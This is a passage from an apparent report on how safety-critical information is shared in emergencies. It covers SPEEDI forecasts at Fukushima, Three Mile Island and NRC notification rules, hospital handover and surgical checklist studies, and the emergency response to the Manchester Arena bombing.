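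On-request sharing worked for the IAEA because it knew what a weather service could calculate and could make a specific request. The people living under the projected plume had not asked, and the agency had no plan to inform them.

### Whether the forecasts would have helped

ICANPS compared the hourly forecasts with the government's orders and suggested what officials could have advised.

| Order | Forecast direction of the plume | Possible advice |
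|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 05:44: leave the area within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north-west to north by 18:00 | Leave in the morning; residents south of the plant should take care in the afternoon |
| 12 March, 18:25: leave the area within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until the next morning | Leave later in the evening |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | South-west, then west to north-west until about 02:00, then south to south-east | Stay indoors, and leave after about 07:00 on 16 March |

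The third case matters most, because the plant released large amounts of radioactive material on 15 and 16 March. Many residents of Minamisoma and Namie left on 15 March despite the order to stay indoors. Those who left after about 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. ICANPS concluded that advice on timing and routes could have prevented this.

Haruki Madarame, the Commission's chairman, disagreed. He called the SPEEDI data "a mere weather report" and said they were worthless without accurate radiation readings, according to Digges (2011), an article for the environmental group Bellona that drew on Associated Press reporting. The science ministry argued in its own July 2012 review that nobody could know how accurate the predictions were without information from the reactors. Parliament's investigators also thought the forecasts had limited value for evacuation decisions,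 and recommended better emergency measurements.

Madarame was right that the hourly forecasts could not show whether a town needed to evacuate. But the government had already ordered people to leave the 10 km and 20 km zones, and knowing the plume's direction was useful to them even without a dose estimate. SPEEDI officials told the Associated Press that Madarame had misunderstood the system, and that they could multiply the results by 100 if the real release turned out to be 100 times the assumed one.

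The ministry's objection can be tested against measurements. Masamichi Chino of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which had received the hourly forecasts, compared them with readings from monitoring posts near the plant. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, he found that the forecasts got the plume's movements broadly right on 12, 15 and 16 March, but were often off by two or three hours. They failed on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when there was almost no wind. He could not check them on 14 March or for most of 13 March, because the plume went out to sea.

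Some of the forecasts that NISA ordered were more accurate because they added up doses or fallout over several hours, so small timing errors cancelled out. On 15 March, NISA's emergency centre asked for a prediction after workers heard an explosion at about 06:00. It had the result by 06:51, and the map showed the contamination that would cover the area north-west of the plant by evening.

Chino's check relied on readings that Fukushima Prefecture published in September 2012, so officials could not have done it during the accident. But they had one sign that the forecasts were sound. On 15 March the science ministry sent a monitoring team north-west because of SPEEDI's predictions, and that evening the team measured 330 microsieverts per hour in Namie.

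ICANPS's suggested timing also benefits from hindsight. The hourly forecasts covered only the next two hours, so at 11:00 on 15 March they could not have shown that the following morning would be safer. But the Off-site Center had a 24-hour forecast, delivered at 02:32 that day, which showed radiation rising south of the plant in the morning and north-west of it in the evening. That forecast would have given residents good reason not to leave towards the north-west that evening.

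The forecasts could also have kept people out of one shelter. As officials prepared to vent a reactor, SPEEDI predicted that the plume would pass directly over Karino Elementary School in Namie, about 10 km from the plant, yet the school became an evacuation centre where about 400 people gathered, according to Newsday's *Japan ignored its own radiation forecasts*. Without the forecasts, the mayor later bused some of them to another part of the town that was also in the plume's predicted path.

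Sharing the forecasts would probably have reduced some people's exposure, but there is no evidence that it would have prevented illness. Nobody knows what dose the people at the school received. In late March the authorities checked children's thyroids in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found no readings above the screening level.

### What Japan changed

Japan replaced NISA and the Commission with a single regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012. Under its emergency guidelines, people within about 5 km of a plant evacuate when the reactor's condition reaches a set level, if possible before any release. People between about 5 and 30 km away stay indoors at first, and measured dose rates then determine who must leave. They evacuate within hours where the rate reaches 500 microsieverts per hour, and move away within about a week where it reaches 20. In October 2014 the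 Authority decided not to use SPEEDI for these decisions, because nobody can reliably predict when a damaged plant will release radioactive material, or how much. The government agreed in 2016 that prefectures could use such forecasts at their own discretion.

The new rules are closer to the view of parliament's investigators than to that of ICANPS. They also reduce the need to request or interpret a forecast during an accident, because the thresholds are fixed in advance. The rules would have required people to move away within about a week at both of the March 2011 readings, 125 and 330 microsieverts per hour.

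Thresholds based on measured radiation can be used only when the monitoring instruments are working. In 2011 the earthquake and tsunami disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts, 18 of them because they could no longer transmit data. Systematic monitoring did not begin until 15 March, after the first venting and two explosions. Chino recommended using forecasts and measurements together, with forecasts guiding the timing of evacuation until enough instruments are working.

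## Three Mile Island and the reporting rules for US reactors

On 28 March 1979, a valve failed at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A valve had failed in the same way eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and its engineers had worked out what operators should do if the failure happened again, but the company had not told its customers. The operators at Three Mile Island could not have asked for this information, which they needed most, because they did not know it existed.

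### The Davis-Besse warning

In both plants, water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. On 24 September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. Water and steam escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose, because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they shut off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The fuel survived, so the event was a near miss.

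Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had looked into the event at Davis-Besse, wrote to seven colleagues on 1 November 1977. He proposed telling customers exactly when operators could safely stop the emergency pumps. A colleague in the department that dealt with customers replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done what their training told them to do.

Kelly took the matter to Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling. On 9 February 1978 Dunn warned the manager of licensing, whose section dealt with the regulator, that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. A week later Dunn revised his proposed instruction to meet an objection, and thought this had resolved the issue.

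The customer department still did not send the instruction, because its staff worried that leaving the pumps running could fill the whole system with water and cause a different kind of damage. On 3 August 1978 Donald Hallman, a manager in the department, asked about this risk in a memo to Bruce Karrasch, who ran the section that could answer the question. Hallman never got a written answer, and the department did not send the instruction before the accident.

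The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if Babcock & Wilcox had heeded it. That judgement assumes that the operators would have followed Dunn's instruction. The assumption is safer here than at West, Texas, where the data sheets gave firefighters poor advice, because Dunn's instruction concerned the action that the operators got wrong. The Commission also counted nine earlier occasions on which relief valves had stuck open at the company's plants. The company had neither told its customers about them nor stressed them in its training.

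The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had also investigated Davis-Besse. One of its officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators might make this mistake, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, sent the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis of the problem. Neither the NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox alerted the plants, and the President's Commission found that both had disregarded earlier warnings.

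At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, Part 21 of the NRC's regulations already required companies that supplied nuclear plants to notify the NRC of any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Suppliers had to decide what counted as a defect, and a gap in the operating instructions was not obviously one. Reports also went to the NRC, so they would have reached other plants only if the NRC had passed them on.

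The memos on the pumps read like an unresolved disagreement, with no sign that anyone wanted to hide the problem. Other papers from the company look worse. DeYoung (1979), in *Potential 10 CFR Part 21 Violations by B&W*, wrote that they described at least two significant safety issues with the water level in Davis-Besse's steam generators that the company had not reported to the NRC. DeYoung was deputy staff director of the NRC's own inquiry into the accident, and his team saw the papers only because the President's Commission had subpoenaed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* records that NRC investigators took up the question that autumn.

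### Who learned what on 28 March 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island followed the same course as the Davis-Besse event, but the reactor was at nearly full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, but the plant released little radiation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | Pumps supplying water to the steam generators stop, the reactor shuts down, and the relief valve opens and sticks |
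| 06:22 | An operator closes a backup valve and stops the leak |
| 06:56 | The plant declares a site emergency |
| 07:02 | The plant calls the state's emergency management agency, which alerts the state's radiation experts |
| Soon after 07:00 | The plant calls the NRC's regional office and reaches an answering service |
| 07:24 | The plant declares a general emergency, the most serious class |
| 07:45 | The NRC's regional office opens, and its staff learn of the accident |
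| 07:50 | The state agency tells the governor |
| About 08:00 | NRC headquarters learns of the accident |
| 09:15 | The mayor of Harrisburg hears about it from a Boston radio station |
| 10:05 | The first NRC inspectors reach the plant |
| 13:50 | Hydrogen burns inside the reactor building, and the pressure there jumps |

Most of the delay in reporting the accident came before the first call. The plant told the state just over three hours after the accident began, six minutes after declaring an emergency. The staff knew something was wrong but did not know what it was. George Kunder, a senior engineer who reached the control room before 05:00, later testified that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low.

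Later in the day the control room had information that NRC headquarters lacked. Technicians measured temperatures of more than 2,000°F in parts of the core that morning. The station manager distrusted these readings because others were implausibly low. Some people in the control room also noticed the jump in pressure at 13:50, but NRC headquarters did not hear of it until 30 March.

Investigators disagreed about the reason. The NRC's Special Inquiry Group, an independent team led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded in 1980 that the evidence did not establish that the plant's staff had wilfully withheld information. Majority staff of the House Interior Committee concluded in 1981 that managers had failed to pass on facts they understood to bear on the accident's severity. Both groups had to infer what tired people had understood at the time, and the distrust of the temperature readings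 fits either account.

### Deadlines by class of event

In April 1979 the NRC told plant owners to call it within an hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition, and to keep the line open afterwards. It also installed the Emergency Notification System, a set of dedicated telephone lines between the plants and its operations centre, so that a caller would not reach an answering service again. The centre has staff on duty day and night.

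The NRC turned the call into a regulation, section 50.72, in 1980. In 1983 it rewrote that section and added section 50.73, on written reports. According to an NRC analysis, the agency amended the list of non-emergency events in 1992 and 2000. The main deadlines are now as follows.

| Trigger | What the plant must do | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency of any class | Notify state and local authorities | 15 minutes from the declaration |
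| The same | Call the NRC | Immediately after the state and local calls, and within an hour of the declaration |
| The plant declares an alert or a higher class | Start automatic transmission of plant data | One hour from the declaration |
| Certain non-emergency events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or the injection of emergency cooling water | Call the NRC | Four hours from the occurrence |
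| Other non-emergency events, such as a seriously degraded safety barrier | Call the NRC | Eight hours from the occurrence |
| Most of these events, and some others | Send a written report | 60 days from discovery |

The four classes of emergency, from least to most serious, are an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. Each plant's emergency plan lists the instrument readings and conditions that put the plant in each class.

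Three Mile Island would have met the first two deadlines. The state heard six minutes after the declaration, and the NRC's regional staff heard 49 minutes after it. The four-hour limit for the shutdown would not have expired until 08:00, by which time the NRC knew. For a case like this, the later rules made a difference to the period before the declaration. A plant must now be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that the conditions for one have been met. The time limit therefore starts when the evidence is available to staff rather than when they decide to declare, though they still have to recognise what the instruments show.

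After its first call, the plant must report at once if conditions get worse, the emergency class changes, or the plant behaves in a way its staff do not understand. It must also keep a telephone channel open if the NRC requests one. On-request sharing works well at this stage because the NRC already knows about the accident and has engineers who know what to ask.

The written report, called a licensee event report, is for people who want to learn from the event. It must give the plant's condition beforehand, what happened and when, the cause of each failure or human error, the consequences for safety and the planned corrections. It must also mention earlier similar events that the owner knows about, but only those at the same plant, so under this rule a report from Three Mile Island would not have had to mention Davis-Besse.

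### The notification worksheet

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Plant Event Notification Worksheet* (NRC Form 361, 2000) sets out what a plant's caller should be ready to tell the duty officer. It has spaces for the caller's name and callback number, the times of the event and the call, and the reactor's power before and after the event. The caller marks the emergency class or the non-emergency category, then describes the event, including whether all systems functioned as required and whether anything was "unusual or not understood". The caller also marks whether the plant has told, has not told, or will tell the NRC's resident inspector, the state, local authorities, other agencies and the press.

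In 1979, an answering service could take a name and a number but could not ask about reactor power or failed equipment. The form's question about anything not understood would have suited the control room especially well. Kunder had something to report under it before 05:00, and anyone who had seen the pressure jump could have reported that on a follow-up call in the afternoon. Staff who distrust a reading can report it there without vouching for it. The boxes for other recipients would have shown the NRC whether local officials had been told, although the plant could still have left someone else to notify the mayor of Harrisburg.

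The most damaging omission came two days later, on 30 March, when a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem per hour directly above a vent at the plant. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff near Washington had just calculated that a release might produce the same dose rate on the ground outside the site. When they heard the reading, nobody established where the crew had taken it, and an NRC official telephoned the state to recommend evacuation. The governor did not order a general evacuation, but that day he advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. On a second page of the worksheet, the caller marks whether a release is liquid or gaseous and whether it has left the site, and gives the monitor readings for each release point. The NRC's *Non-Power Reactor (NPR) Event Notification Worksheet* (2023), for research reactors, has a similar section and directs the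 caller to put details in the event description.

Plants must make the call but don't have to fill in the worksheet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Plant Event Notification Worksheet* (2024) describes the form as a voluntary collection that takes about 30 minutes, and the Commission's *Draft Supporting Statement for NRC Form 361* presents it as a tool for easier communication with headquarters. The form helps even a caller who has left it blank, because the duty officer asks for the information in the same order. However, it cannot supply knowledge that the caller lacks. Before 06:22 a caller from Three Mile Island would probably have left out the stuck valve, because a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The best measurements of the effects of such structured messages come from hospitals.

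### Automatic data from the plant

The Emergency Response Data System, which the NRC made compulsory in 1991, sends some of the information by computer, without a caller. Once a plant has declared an alert or a higher emergency class, it must connect its computer to the NRC's, which then receives new readings every 15 to 60 seconds. For a reactor of the Three Mile Island type, these include the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, the temperature at the top of the core, the flow from the emergency pumps, the pressure and hydrogen inside the reactor building, radiation levels and the wind.

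With such a link, the NRC would have received the jump in pressure at 13:50 within about a minute, regardless of how the control room interpreted it. It might not have received the actual core temperatures, because the plant's computer printed question marks for any reading above 700°F, and technicians got the real values only by measuring the wires by hand. An automatic link also transmits any errors that the instruments or the computer introduce into the plant's data.

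The plant sends the data only after it declares an emergency. Under this rule, the NRC could have gone without them until almost 08:00 on 28 March 1979. The Japanese system that was meant to supply SPEEDI with reactor data failed for a different reason, losing power and its data line on the first afternoon of the Fukushima accident. The NRC's rules also require the plant to telephone, so the regulator can still get information if the data link fails.

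### Sharing experience among plants

The nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to pass on lessons from incidents to plant operators. A report to the regulator would not have told the operators at Three Mile Island how to handle a stuck valve. INPO's members send it accounts of equipment failures and mistakes, including events too minor for an NRC report. Its staff compare these with the written reports to the NRC and with events abroad, pick out those that could recur elsewhere, and send every member an analysis. For the most important events, they add recommendations that each plant must act on. INPO teams visit plants about every two years to check whether they have done so, a follow-up that Dunn's memo never had.

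INPO keeps most of these analyses confidential, on the grounds that members would otherwise write less candidly. It gave copies to the NRC on condition that the agency did not publish them. A public interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for access, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. The court held that the government could keep commercial information confidential if the holder had supplied it voluntarily and would not normally release it to the public. It kept a less protective test for information that the government had compelled. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep such sharing voluntary, and it means that people living near a plant cannot read the industry's most candid accounts of its failures.

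A later incident at Davis-Besse showed that a plant can receive warnings and still fail to act on them. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. Other plants had reported cracks and acid leaks of this kind for years. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to review and follow up that experience adequately.

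### The dispute over non-emergency calls

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in August 2018 to abolish every non-emergency notification. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Non-Emergency Events* (2018) opened the petition, PRM-50-116, to public comment. The industry argued that the notification calls duplicate other channels. NRC inspectors work at every plant and hear about such events from its staff, and a written report follows in most cases.

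The NRC received 16 submissions on the petition. Magnuson (2019), in *Magnuson Public Comment Regarding Petition to Eliminate 10 CFR 50.72 Non-Emergency Notification*, opposed it and proposed renaming non-emergency events "significant events". In November 2020 the NRC's staff asked its commissioners to approve taking up the petition (Doane, 2020, *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements*). The agency announced that it would do so in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021), and said in a letter that its aim was to reduce unnecessary reporting.

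The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) accepted only part of the request, recommending the removal of six notifications and keeping most of the others. In a later paper on the proposed rule, NRC staff gave three grounds for dropping a notification: the event is not important to safety, it needs no prompt action from the NRC, or the agency can track it by other means. For some events, the plant could report in another way.

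The calls only partly duplicate what the NRC learns from its inspectors and from written reports. An inspector at the plant may know about an event within hours but is not there around the clock, and the written report can take 60 days. The NRC also uses the calls to list events on its public website, and telling an inspector does not by itself get an event listed. Most importantly, the non-emergency list covers events like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, in which the plant recovers before anyone declares an emergency. If the whole list had been abolished, the prompt calls would have covered accidents but very few near misses.

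The event reporting worksheets take little time to complete. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, a summary of an official notice from 2026, gives an estimate of 563 worksheet responses a year across all types of facility, taking 281.5 hours in total. That figure excludes the larger effort of deciding whether an event is reportable, which engineers may have to do while they are still dealing with the event.

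In October 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Petition for Rulemaking Dockets for 2018* still listed the petition as under consideration in rulemaking. The NRC has meanwhile kept using the worksheets. *NRC Form 361* (2024) had approval until 31 July 2026, and the agency took comments on a renewal until 22 June. In May 2026 it added a version, *NRC Form 361S* (2026), for plants licensed under Part 53, its newer set of rules for reactors of any design. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole within 18 months, so a broader rewrite may supersede the proposal to drop the six notifications.

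## Prescribed messages in hospital handovers and at the Manchester Arena bombing

Doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift want the next doctor to know what matters and usually gain nothing by withholding it, but they still leave things out. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the evening handover is especially risky because the night doctor looks after more patients, has met few of them and gets less help from senior staff. Hospitals are therefore a good place to study what a structured message adds when people already have a reason to share information.

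### The I-PASS handover

I-PASS is a mnemonic for the five parts of a handover. The patient in the right-hand column is invented.

| Item | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | She could get worse tonight |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current plan | A six-year-old with asthma, admitted this morning, who needs her inhaler every two hours |
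| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | Check her breathing at 22:00 |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If she needs the inhaler every hour, call intensive care |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiving doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The night doctor repeats the plan and asks who is on call |

In the first four parts, the outgoing doctor gives information without being asked. The fifth sets aside time for the receiver to ask for more, once they have heard enough to know what to ask. To prepare the contingency plan, the outgoing doctor also has to think about what the receiver will face, which no one in the student experiments on group discussion had to do.

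Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
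|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care would have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Near misses and other harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The first three rates fell significantly. At each hospital a research nurse went through the records and incident reports and asked the ward nurses about errors, so the study did not rely on doctors to report their own mistakes. The doctors also filled in a survey after each shift. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

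In recordings of 207 handover sessions, doctors covered all five spoken elements (severity, summary, task list, contingency plans and reading back) more often after the programme. Coverage of severity and reading back improved significantly at every hospital, and coverage of the other three elements did so at seven of the nine. The average spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 minutes before the programme.

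The study had no control group, so something else could have reduced the errors. The steady rate of unpreventable harm makes this less likely, because a change in the patients or in the counting would probably have changed that rate too. But at three of the nine hospitals, handovers improved without a significant change in the error rate. Errors with medicines, about half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly either, while diagnostic errors fell by about a third.

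Along with the mnemonic, the hospitals gave doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, had senior staff watch handovers and give feedback, and advertised the scheme with posters. Starmer and colleagues could not tell which parts mattered most. A rule that prescribed the five items without the training would copy only part of what they tested.

Once doctors learn the format, they seem to keep using it. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better 18 months after the intervention. They found no significant change in readmissions or the complications they tracked.

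### The WHO surgical checklist

The operating team confirms the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist aloud, at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation, the site and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the steps that could go wrong, and the team confirms that any necessary antibiotics were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges, and the team discusses recovery.

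Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. The death rate fell by almost half, and health services around the world adopted the checklist. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this policy as a natural experiment, comparing three months of surgery before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

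| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so small benefits remain possible, but a fall as large as the one in the first study does not fit the data.

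### Why the results differed

One explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching their results, which may have made them more careful. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference, but staff in rooms without an observer also knew about the project.

A later trial weakens this explanation. Norwegian researchers introduced the checklist in stages, in random order, which AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* (2015) calls a stepped wedge design. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, reports that across 5,295 operations at two hospitals, 19.9% of patients had complications without the checklist and 11.5% with it. The blogger, a former head of surgery who had introduced a checklist himself, did not think the trial settled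 the question. Deaths across the two hospitals did not fall significantly. The trial is still better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that a checklist can reduce complications where staff use it properly.

Another possibility is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Independent counts elsewhere have been much lower. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*,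 a recent audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations, and paused before the first cut in only 67%.

Deaths at the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This supports the box-ticking explanation, but less strongly than it appears to, because the sickest patients may also be the ones whose teams have no time for a form. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran training or a special introduction, so most did more than distribute the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than late ones. Without independent observers, nobody can tell how often Ontario's surgical teams actually held the discussions.

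Ontario's compliance figures are also the only part of the hospital evidence in which organisations reported on themselves to a government. The ministry required each hospital to report a compliance figure it had produced itself, and almost every hospital reported a nearly perfect one. The rest of the evidence concerns colleagues who wanted each other to have the information. A company that must report its own failure to a regulator may have reasons to fill in a form vaguely, and neither the I-PASS study nor the checklist studies tested whether a fixed format helps prevent that.

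The remaining explanation is that surgery in Ontario was already safe. Its death and complication rates before the checklist were lower than the eight hospitals' rates with it, a point also made in AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Part of the gap comes from the mix of operations. In Ontario, 61% of patients went home without staying in hospital, compared with about 10% in the first study, and a fifth of the procedures were on eyes. But low risk cannot fully explain the result, because the checklist made no significant difference to riskier patients either. Among Ontario's emergency cases, 4.51% died before the checklist was introduced and 4.12% after.

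The results from the eight hospitals fit the low-risk explanation better. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer countries, where the fall could be due to chance. The largest fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, was at a hospital where staff had been giving antibiotics at the right time to only 30% of the patients who needed them. With the checklist, they did so for 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist probably helped there mainly by reminding staff to give antibiotics on time, and a reminder had less to add where staff already did so.

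These explanations are compatible, and probably all contributed. The items on a reporting form should be ones that people often omit and that somebody can act on. It also helps to check a sample of reports independently, because the rate of completed forms reveals little about their content.

More recent work has tried giving the prompts to the recipient. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy*, part of a larger randomised trial, describes a checklist that surgical patients fill in themselves, with 26 items for before the operation and 22 for afterwards. The checklist supports on-request sharing by telling patients what to ask about and encouraging them to raise anything missing with staff.

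### METHANE and the statutory duty to share

British emergency services use a structured message called METHANE to report major incidents. The first crew at the scene sends it to its control room, which should pass it to the other services.

| Letter | What the sender reports |
|---|---|
| M | Whether this is a major incident, and whether anyone has declared it one |
| E | The exact location |
| T | The type of incident |
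| H | Hazards, both present and suspected |
| A | Access: which routes are safe to use |
| N | The number of casualties, and how badly hurt they are |
| E | Which emergency services are there, and which are needed |

Like the notification form for US reactors, METHANE puts the facts in a fixed order, so the person receiving it can notice a gap and ask about it. It is also designed for incidents to which several services respond. A fire commander who hears the hazards and the access route can decide where to send crews without having seen the site.

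METHANE is part of the emergency services' joint operating guidance, while the statutory duty to share information comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and its regulations. The duty applies to Category 1 responders, which include the police, fire and ambulance services and local councils, and Category 2 responders, which include utilities and transport companies. The Cabinet Office's *Formal Information Sharing Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2012) sets out a presumption that responders should share information, mostly through ordinary cooperation, with formal requests as the fallback.

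Before making a formal request, a responder must make sure that it does not already hold the information, that the public cannot reasonably get it, and that there is no other way to obtain it. The request should be in writing, and it must identify or describe the information and give reasons. It may also set a reasonable deadline. The guidance suggests a week for details from an existing plan, and a month if the holder has to collate the information or get someone else's permission.

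The holder must then answer, even if it originally received the information in confidence. It must refuse only if the information is sensitive and there are reasonable grounds to believe that answering would compromise it. The regulations recognise four kinds of sensitive information:

- information whose publication would harm national security
- information whose publication would harm public safety
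- commercially sensitive information
- personal data.

The test for sensitivity is the effect of disclosing information to the public, not to the responder that asked for it. Sensitivity alone does not justify a refusal. The Cabinet Office expected the exception to apply only rarely, because a holder will seldom have good reason to think that the other responder would pass the information on. A holder that refuses must give reasons, unless national security is at stake, and must still share any part that is not sensitive.

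This is a stronger form of on-request sharing than most, since the holder must answer and has few grounds for refusing. It suits planning, when a fire service has weeks to find out what a railway operator would do in an emergency. It is of little use during an emergency, because a commander has no time to write down reasons and must describe the information requested, which they may not know exists. In the first hour of an attack, the services depend on messages that others send without being asked.

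### What the services did not tell each other

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, Salman Abedi detonated a bomb in the City Room, the foyer of Manchester Arena, as a crowd of 14,000 left an Ariana Grande concert. He killed 22 people and injured hundreds. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, published the second volume of his report, on the emergency response, in November 2022.

The emergency response was very uneven. ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021) reported that just over 20 minutes after the explosion, a paramedic and officers from British Transport Police and Greater Manchester Police had entered the foyer. The Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021) reported that no other paramedic entered in the first 40 minutes. The fire service took more than two hours to arrive.

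| Information | Who held it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The police had started Operation Plato, the plan for an attack by roaming gunmen | Greater Manchester Police's force duty officer | He did not tell the fire or ambulance service |
| The scale of the incident | Greater Manchester Police | The force did not declare a major incident until the next day, at least 89 minutes after the explosion |
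| The foyer was safe enough for rescuers to work in | The police commander there | The other services did not base their decisions on his assessment |
| How the ambulance service planned to treat and move the injured | North West Ambulance Service | It did not explain its plans well enough to others |

The fire service's delay shows that a request for information can fail even when the person who needs it knows whom to ask. Andy Berry, the senior firefighter who had to decide where to send crews, phoned the force duty officer but could not get through. He had heard that there might be a gunman, so he sent the crews to gather at a fire station about three miles from the arena. Berry later told the inquiry that the delay was "unacceptable", and ITV News reported that the hearing was told of a "massive" breakdown in communications.

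Police officers were already working in the foyer. According to IFSEC Global, a security industry publication, the chairman's view was that those officers understood the scene best, and that the other services would have needed a good reason to reject their assessment. A METHANE message from the foyer, passed promptly to the fire service, would have given Berry much of what he was trying to find out by telephone. It could not have removed all his doubts, because the sender would also have had to report the suspected gunman as a hazard.

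There is one argument that it helped not to tell the other services about the Operation Plato declaration. Under Operation Plato, paramedics without protective equipment may have to leave areas that a gunman could reach. Richard Horwell, the barrister for Greater Manchester Police, accepted that the force should have told the other services. But he said that Dale Sexton, the force duty officer, had made "a deliberate decision" not to, because he believed that following the policy would force paramedics out of the foyer and lead to deaths, The Independent reported. This was the force's case at the hearings, not a finding of the inquiry.

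Even if Sexton did reason this way, keeping quiet was risky, because it left the ambulance and fire services to make their own decisions without knowing that the police were treating the scene as a possible gun attack. He could have told them about both the declaration and the view of the officers in the foyer, and asked them to agree that staff should stay. Saunders concluded that the services assess risk best when they do it jointly, which they cannot do if one of them withholds information about the main hazard. Part of the problem was a rule that made withdrawal automatic once a piece of information was shared, which gives whoever holds the information a reason not to share it.

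Saunders also found that the ambulance service sent too few paramedics into the foyer, did not use available stretchers to move casualties safely, and did not communicate its intentions sufficiently, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. People waiting for paramedics will act differently if they know that few are coming, for example by starting to carry the injured out themselves.

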